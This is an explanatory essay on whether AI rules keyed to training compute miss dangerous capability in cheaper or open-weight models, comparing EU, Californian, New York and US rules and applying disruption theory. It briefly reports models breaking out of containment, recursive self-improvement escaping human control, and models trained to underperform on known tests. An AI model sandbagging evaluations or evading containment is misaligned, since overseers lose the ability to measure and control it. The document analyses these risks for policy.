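# Does frontier-focused AI governance miss dangerous capability in cheaper models?

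## How AI rules use training compute to decide which models they cover

AI governance is the laws, official policies and company practices that steer how developers build and release artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has dealt with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Lawmakers fear that some models have, or will soon have, dangerous capabilities, which could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a working cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testing every model for these capabilities would be slow and expensive, so the European Union, California and New York all begin with a cruder measure called training compute, the amount of arithmetic that a developer's computers perform while training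 a model. The amount at which a rule starts to apply is called a compute threshold.

Dangerous capability might build up below that threshold, in models that cost less to train, are small, or are free to download, while overseers watch the most expensive ones. People who work on the problem give roughly three answers. One is to watch the frontier first, because the most expensive models reach a dangerous ability before any others and so give the earliest warning. Another is to expect danger from below. People who hold this view draw on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who described how cheap, inferior products improve until they displace the market leaders, and they point out that few rules require anyone to test cheap models. The third is to strengthen defences, by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, on the view that a capability will spread eventually, wherever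 the threshold is set. Someone could hold all three views at once, and much of the disagreement is about how long other developers take to catch up with the frontier.

### Parameters, training and FLOP

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to a large amount of data and adjusting the parameters along the way. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter to make the prediction slightly better. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a long run called pre-training. They usually follow it with shorter rounds of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning,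 which rewards the model for good outputs.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation by a chip, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car travels. Heim and Koessler use the example of the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s running for a year, and more in practice, because real training runs fall short of the peak rate.

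Answering users' questions after training also takes compute. One answer uses very little compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can far exceed the compute used in training. The thresholds in this section exclude the compute used to answer users.

Training produces a file of the model's parameters, also called weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests and close accounts. Or it can publish the file, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. The developer can't recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

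### The estimate C = 6ND

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a standard language model, a simple formula comes close:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a guess, which takes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. The formula ignores some smaller computations, mainly those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other, but they rarely matter for a legal threshold.

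Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10 percent under the EU's line of 10^25. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would carry the model over it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on the same proportionality reasoning. The Commission, the EU's executive, favors training compute because it combines model size and data size into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission acknowledges that this number is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

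With a margin of 10 percent, it matters what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the research linking compute to performance measures only that. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pre-training in the usual case and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Adding 1 percent to the model above brings it to 9.1 × 10^24, still under the threshold, while adding 14 percent brings it to 10.3 × 10^24, which is over. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the definition matters more than it did. Heim and Koessler also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while adding very little to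 the FLOP count.

### The American threshold of 2023, now revoked

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first working compute threshold at 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies training models above it had to report to the federal government on their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (the letter codes of DNA and proteins), the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones.

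President Trump's administration revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). State law still uses the 10^26 figure, but none of the rules below keeps the separate threshold for biological models. A specialised biology model probably falls outside all of these rules whatever its compute, because the EU's marker for a general-purpose model is the ability to generate language, images or video, and California's definition requires broad training data and general output. The 2023 drafters had at least allowed for the possibility that a model trained with little compute on the right data could be more worrying than one trained with far more compute without that data.

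### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has two compute thresholds, and the lower one helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines treat it as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute (17 trillion tokens, if compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens). Under the guidelines, a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP still doesn't count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of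 the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model falls into the Act's upper class.

That upper class is for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated in July 2026, a model is presumed to belong there once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or expecting to cross it, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, from the trade news site PPC Land. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a procedure the provider can use to show that a particular model doesn't present systemic risks.

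Providers in the upper class have heavier duties, listed in *Article 55*, RGPD's reprint of the legal text. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattack. These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

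Under Article 51, the Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the upper class. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

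This power could address much of the worry about cheap models, but the standard for using it rises with the frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a cheap model in 2028 could do what alarmed regulators about the best model of 2026, it would trail the frontier by two years and probably could not be designated for its capabilities. It might still be designated for its impact, since the European Commission describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. It is hard to guess whether the Commission would apply that description to a model that is dangerous but neither advanced nor widely used.

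The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Their reported work so far includes questions for two frontier companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which models broke out of containment.

People who modify someone else's model become providers, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission's rough marker for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The law firm Slaughter and May explains the rule in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or some 16,000 A100s running at full speed for a week. Someone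 who downloads that model and removes its safeguards needs a tiny fraction of that compute.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when advances in algorithms or hardware make it necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Part of the complaint is that the threshold has become too easy to cross, which is the opposite of the concern about cheaper models. The July text keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a later section covers the rival proposals for changing it.

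### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and is a large frontier developer if their revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The 100-billion-parameter model from the worked example uses about one-eleventh of the threshold compute, so it is not a frontier model under the law.

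Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

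Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to them. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations therefore has duties under the law but does not face this penalty for neglecting them.

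California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another finding, they accepted that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need new legislation. The statute has no equivalent of the EU's power of designation. It encourages but does not require reports of incidents with models below the threshold. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it must keep them focused on models and developers "at the frontier". That requirement makes the reviews more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it.

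The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and much of the same wording. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of oversight. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

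The amendment to the RAISE Act removed a clause that would have covered some cheaper models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the change, describes a first version that also covered models of similar capability derived from a frontier model, as long as the compute for them cost more than $5 million. That would have included some cases of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The first version also defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million in total on compute. Lawmakers replaced this with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

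### The federal framework of June 2026

The federal government no longer uses training compute to decide which models to cover. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

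A capability test could flag a dangerous model that cost very little to train, but the order limits how useful its test is for this. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The government therefore learns only about the models developers choose to submit, and a newcomer offering lower-priced and at first weaker models has little reason to submit one. The test covers cyber capability but not biology. Because the process is classified, a small developer also can't check for itself where the threshold is.

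### Cheap to train, small, and open-weight

People often conflate three properties when they discuss models "below the frontier". A model is cheap to train if its training compute is low, which determines how many organisations could make one. A model is small if it runs on consumer hardware, which today means under about 30 billion parameters. Its size determines who can use it at home, where no provider sees the requests. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the parameters, which determines who can alter it and whether anyone can withdraw it.

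The first two are matters of arithmetic. The table applies 6ND to four invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The last is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so N counts only those.

| Parameters | Training compute | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over the states' 10^26? | Runs on an ordinary home computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
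| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |
| 1 trillion, all active | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| 1 trillion, 30 billion active | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |

The table has no column for openness because none of these numbers determine whether a model's weights are public. The developer of any model in the table could publish the weights or keep them private, and companies do keep small models private.

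Small models nearly always take little compute to train. A developer would have to train a 30-billion-parameter model on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. But a model trained with relatively little compute can still be too big for a home computer, as the 100-billion-parameter model is. Its training compute is well over the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP but under the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, where the duties to assess severe risks begin. A later section covers where real models fall.

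A trillion-parameter open-weight model is neither small nor cheap in the ordinary sense. Even stored at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes, while a good home graphics card holds a few dozen. A sparse design can bring training compute below the EU's threshold, but 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP still requires millions of dollars' worth of chip time. If such a model could write working cyberattacks, that would be worrying evidence of what people can download, but very little evidence of what a laptop can do. Most people who wanted to misuse the model would have to rent servers to run it, and the company renting them out could in principle notice.

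## The case for watching the most expensive models first

People who defend compute thresholds concede much of what critics say about them. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and more able models tend to be more dangerous. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities get worse for a while as models grow, others seem to appear all at once, and the harm an ability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes. Heim and Koessler claim only that regulators need an inexpensive way to decide which models to examine closely, and that compute is the best measure available for this.

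A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, so security for the weights can be in place during training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold mostly catches developers who can afford to run tests. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for 10^25, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff.

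A developer could try to stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods, this produces a weaker model. Capability tests are easier to game, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test without removing the ability. They also come too late to shape the training run, and their results can shift with small changes in wording. A model may have an ability even if testers fail to draw it out.

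In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Matteo Pistillo and three co-authors reach nearly the same view. They want a threshold to work as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Crossing it should bring duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Any stricter duties should then depend on the test results. They compare this with American pollution rules, under which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller risk assessment. Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

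The alternative to compute thresholds is to test every new model directly for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. The article was responding to California's governor, who a month earlier had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a compute threshold, and had questioned whether compute was the right basis for regulation. It limits the case for thresholds to "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon develop. For racial bias or sexual deepfakes, which models of any size can produce, it recommends other rules.

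So the filter depends on the premise that new dangerous abilities show up first in the models that use the most compute. If they often show up elsewhere, the filter removes the wrong models.

### Why the largest spender gets there first

The fullest argument for that premise comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start with a developer who spends i dollars on compute for a training run. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, which here means a technical score such as how well the model predicts text:

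p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations that i dollars buy, and f_a gives the performance p that those operations produce. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same spending yields more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance over time. People who worry about cheap models tend to have the access effect in mind, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the same gains also advance the frontier, because the performance effect applies equally to the largest budgets.

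Heim and Pilz imagine three developers: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Capability X, say the ability to write working cyberattacks, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At time 0, nobody can afford to reach that level. By time 1, efficiency has improved enough for the large company to reach X. The smaller company reaches it at time 2 and the individual at time 3. In their version for general readers, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large company has already reached a still more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the smaller company reaches X.

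How long is the wait between time 1 and time 2? The paper gives no number, but its assumptions imply a formula. If the cost of any given capability falls by a factor g each year, and the leader spends R times as much as a follower, then

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose the leader spends 100 times as much as the follower and costs fall threefold a year (both numbers are invented). The follower matches the leader's capabilities about 4.2 years later. If costs fall tenfold a year, the lag is two years. On these assumptions, the lag doesn't depend on the capability, so a regulator could estimate the warning time before knowing which capability to expect.

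Real lags look much shorter than that. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Import AI (2026), found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If costs fall threefold a year, followers six months behind would have to spend nearly 60 percent as much as the leader. If they spend far less, either costs are falling much faster or they are getting some of their ability in a way the simple model leaves out.

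Little of this is evidence. The order in which the three developers reach X follows from the assumption that everyone climbs the same curve and the leader has the biggest budget. Pilz and colleagues say that their curves are conceptual. They cite GPT-4, the first model known to pass 10^25 FLOP, which showed unfamiliar abilities in mathematics and coding. This is a good example of a leader finding something new, but it is the only one they give. The four research papers and summaries above also don't support the case independently, since Lennart Heim co-authored all of them.

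Pilz and colleagues list three simplifications: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from new efficiencies, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the assumption of constant budgets strengthens the leader's position, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

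Frontier companies probably also gain an advantage from their methods, since they now keep the best ones secret and some may help only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes a test of whether the benefits of methods depend on scale, using nanoGPT, a small language model used in research. One group of techniques helped at every size tested, with a combined benefit equivalent to using up to 3.5 times more compute. Another group made the smallest models worse than the baseline but matched it as the models grew. This is rather weak support for the leader's advantage, because the second group never beat the baseline at the sizes tested, and the first group is just as useful to a developer with little money.

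The third simplification matters most for the warning, because once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, other people have the capability without paying to train a model.

### What the warning is for

Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for the time between when a leading company discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious or careless people get it. They want leading companies to warn governments during this period so that governments can prepare. Governments could fix vulnerable software, restrict laboratory supplies, or limit irresponsible developers' access to compute to make the period last longer. Heim and Pilz claim only that watching the leaders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

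Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a more optimistic version of this argument, about the threat of an AI takeover. It puts closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, they can use that time to warn people about dangerous open-weight models and help plan a response. The argument depends heavily on this condition, and the same post says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

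The warning has had one fairly good test in practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the most advanced model at the time, which had strong hacking abilities, and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". According to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 later reached the same level. By his dates, it was released around the end of August or the start of September, roughly five months after Anthropic's announcement.

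People disagree about how useful the warning was. A few weeks before that post, Lambert had written that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, since more than a month with GLM-5.3 had brought little public evidence of harm. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and an uptick in reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". By 30 October he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

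A mild summer is hard to interpret. It could mean that the warning succeeded, if companies spent those months patching their software, or that the danger was overstated to begin with. Lambert's complaint is partly about overstatement. He thinks prominent people used language that led the federal government to see Mythos as a cyberweapon. If officials come to think the April warning was inflated, they may take the next one less seriously.

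### Dangers that may arise only at the frontier

Apart from any early warning it gives, the frontier may be worth watching because some dangers arise there first. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the biggest current problem is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until people can no longer contain the result. The post, whose author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that current open-weight models are neither intelligent enough for this nor able to work for long enough. It adds that a smaller laboratory with a good enough model would still lack the compute to run the experiments that AI research requires. On this view, the remedy is to stop frontier development, and banning open-weight models is unnecessary.

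The leading companies are openly working towards the danger danielms describes. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years, with people eventually only reading the results. She would "regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god".

danielms also thinks that the gap between the frontier companies' internal models and open-weight ones is "probably widening" in AI research. That can be true even though the AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber skills narrowing. A follower may catch up quickly at finding software bugs, which is a fairly contained task, and slowly at running a research programme. If so, no single lag describes how far behind the followers are, and the argument for watching the frontier is much stronger for loss of control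 than for hacking.

Still, the claim that dangerous capabilities appear only at the frontier is too strong beyond the next few years. Pilz and colleagues consider a leading developer that realises a model is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. As efficiency improves, more developers become able to build such a model, and eventually one of them may deploy it. Their analysis also implies that a pause by the leader works best while few developers have the capability, because followers keep catching up during the pause.

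The compute in danielms's argument is the total a laboratory can devote to research, across thousands of experiments, whereas legal thresholds count the operations used to train one model. The two usually go together, since the companies with the largest training runs also own the most chips. But a company could automate its research with a model below the threshold, and the threshold would not detect that.

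### When the warning doesn't come

Even if the leading model reaches a dangerous capability first, overseeing that model gives warning only if someone notices the capability and tells people who can act. The models behind it must also be developing along the same path.

Pilz and colleagues accept that without rigorous testing, a developer may not discover a dangerous ability until the model is widely available, including to malicious people. The leading developer still reaches the ability first, but nobody knows, and the first sign may be an attack. New techniques can also bring out abilities after testing ends. Heim and Koessler suggest testing models with the best available enhancements, repeating the tests periodically, and perhaps setting the compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for techniques not yet invented. They doubt that such techniques would let a small model overtake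 a much larger one, because the larger model can use them too, and some work better at scale.

A company that finds a dangerous capability may still keep quiet about it. A frightening test result can delay a product or bring in regulators, and Pilz and colleagues admit that companies' incentives may not favour dealing with the most severe risks. If the leading company stays silent, governments learn about the capability when a follower publishes it, and by then most of the critical period has passed. Defenders of the position therefore want testing and reporting to be compulsory, and some of the companies now agree, at least in part. According to Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours.

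Models that stay inside the company are harder to watch. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that even a short delay gives human researchers more time to study the model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants a longer wait, such as 60 days, that would begin only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his reasoning that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. Patel's rule would also help anyone relying on early warning, because outsiders could examine the model before the company used it to develop the next one, whereas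 under Amodei's rule they may not know that it exists.

Finally, watching the most expensive models may give no warning of a danger that comes from a different kind of system. Biology is the standard example. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A company that builds chatbots might test its largest model carefully and learn nothing about what a specialised tool can do. Heim and Koessler don't have much of a reply. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because the tools' capabilities depend far more on data quality than on compute, and because so many people can afford the compute that a threshold low enough to catch the tools might be unworkable. They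 would leave part of this risk to other kinds of regulation.

If the leader publishes its weights, the delay disappears and everyone reaches X on the same day. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leaders to give their weights only to responsible researchers. Gold, by contrast, wants a law requiring open weights for any model offered to the public. He believes this would slow the race, and it might, but it would also end the head start that a public warning depends on.

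Leaders might also stop being far ahead. A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes models of AI progress in which each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement, so that "meek" models with modest budgets come close to the best. The performance effect then fades while the access effect continues. Pilz and colleagues allow for this, and add that a lead in performance shrinks fastest where there is a ceiling on how useful a model can be. Their distinction between performance and capability still partly supports watching the most expensive models first. Abilities can appear abruptly, so a leader with only slightly better scores might still be the first to find a new one, though it would have less time to warn others before cheaper models caught up.

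Even if a leader finds X, reports it promptly and keeps the weights private, the followers' models may still fall below the threshold when they reach X, and the rules that led to the leader's report would not require the followers to test for it. Transformer's article does not address whether thresholds should eventually be lowered to cover these models. Pistillo and his co-authors end with a list of questions for further research, the last of which is how the law should deal with risks from systems below the threshold.

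## The case from disruption theory that danger builds up in cheap models

Disruption theory explains why well-run companies overlook cheap competitors until it is too late. If overseers behave like those companies, they will still be watching the leading developers when a trailing developer's model reaches a dangerous capability. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the theory in the 1990s from the history of hard disk drives. Of the 17 fairly large firms that made the drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk drive operation had failed or been sold by 1995.

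### What happened to the makers of large disk drives

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) collected the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that established firms led whenever a new technology improved drives in ways existing customers already valued, such as capacity, though he had expected to find that technology had moved too fast for those firms. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing a finer kind of recording head, and the few newcomers that tried to enter the market with these heads all failed. Christensen calls such improvements sustaining innovations.

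The leading firms lost to much simpler products. In Christensen's theory, a disruptive innovation starts out worse than the established product by the usual measures but has other qualities that matter to customers at the edge of the market. In 1981 a typical drive with 5.25-inch disks held 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drives in minicomputers (machines about the size of a desk) held 60. The smaller drive took five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, so manufacturers could put it in a desktop computer.

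The 8-inch drive had itself been the inferior newcomer a few years earlier. Makers of mainframes, the largest business computers, wanted 300 to 400 megabytes, and the first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40. The entrants sold them for minicomputers instead, because the established 14-inch drives were too big and expensive for those machines. The disk capacity of a typical mainframe grew by 15 percent a year, while that of new 14-inch drives grew by 22 percent. At those rates, if new 14-inch drives exactly met the typical mainframe's needs, those released five years later would offer about a third more capacity than it needed. Christensen calls it overshoot when leading products improve beyond what most customers can use. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40 percent a year, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for the cheaper mainframes. Every maker of 14-inch drives eventually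 left the industry.

Two-thirds of those companies never sold an 8-inch drive. The rest were about two years late, although their drives performed as well as the entrants'. So they had the skill, and Christensen's explanation is that their customers didn't want the product.

His best-documented example is Seagate, which had pioneered 5.25-inch drives. In early 1985 its engineers showed customers a working 3.5-inch drive. The customers, who made desktop computers, wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and the prototype held only 20, at a higher cost per megabyte. Seagate cancelled it, reasoning that the same engineers would earn the company more by improving the larger drives. Its executives had judged their own market correctly, but a start-up, Conner Peripherals, then sold 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate entered the 3.5-inch market in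 1988, just as the small drives became good enough for desktops.

### Footholds and the profit motive

*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) describes two kinds of foothold where an entrant can start. A low-end foothold consists of customers who already buy the leader's product but would accept something worse for less money. Small steel mills started this way, and one of them, Nucor, took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steelmakers. A new-market foothold consists of people who had been going without the product. Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations while school librarians made do with carbon paper, until other companies brought out personal copiers in the late 1970s.

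*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) attributes both the leader's neglect of the low end and the entrants' move out of their foothold to the pursuit of profit. A leader can earn more by giving up its least profitable customers and serving demanding ones. The entrants then compete only with each other, and prices fall. To earn better margins, they improve the product and follow the leader upmarket, since no company makes more money by moving down. Researchers dispute how often industries follow this pattern, as a later section describes.

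### How an entrant can become dangerous without catching up

In Christensen's theory, an entrant only has to become good enough for the leader's customers, not match the leader. For AI safety, the corresponding threshold is the capability someone needs to cause serious harm.

Suppose that the leading model's performance is 10 and grows 20 percent a year, while a cheap entrant's is 4 and grows 25 percent. Suppose also that serious harm takes a performance of 8. All these numbers are invented. The entrant passes the bar when

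4 × 1.25^t = 8, so t = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1 years

and it catches the leader when

4 × 1.25^t = 10 × 1.2^t, so t = ln 2.5 / ln(1.25 / 1.2) ≈ 22.4 years

After 3.1 years the leader's performance is about 17.6, more than twice the entrant's. The entrant would rank far behind the leader and still be dangerous. The first equation doesn't include the leader's growth rate. An entrant that grew by only 15 percent a year would keep falling further behind, yet it would pass the bar after about five years.

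None of this contradicts the case for watching the frontier first. The leader passed 8 more than a year before the example begins, so an overseer who noticed would have had about 4.3 years' warning. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks a model is safe because it is far from the frontier.

The result depends heavily on the bar staying where it is. If defences improve, an attacker needs a more capable model each year to do the same damage. With the same entrant, and a bar that starts at 8, the times are:

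| Yearly change in the bar | Time until the entrant passes it |
|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 2.1 years |
| Fixed | 3.1 years |
| Rises 10% | 5.4 years |
| Rises 20%, as fast as the leader improves | 17 years |
| Rises 25% or more | Never |

The bar for hacking probably moves. An attacker needs to find flaws that defenders haven't already fixed, so if defenders search their software with the leading model, the bar rises roughly as fast as the leading models improve. But this holds only for systems that somebody maintains. For a hospital running ten-year-old software, the bar stays where it was. For other harms the bar may hardly move, because the chemistry of a known poison doesn't change, although governments can make the ingredients harder to buy. The bar can also fall, for example when people share better tools and instructions for getting dangerous work out of a model.

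The equations also assume that capability grows smoothly and that one number can measure it. If an ability appears abruptly, the entrant could pass the bar much earlier or later than its average performance suggests.

### DeepSeek as a disruptive entrant

In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that competed with those of the big American companies at a much lower cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent in a day, according to the Spanish business school IESE.

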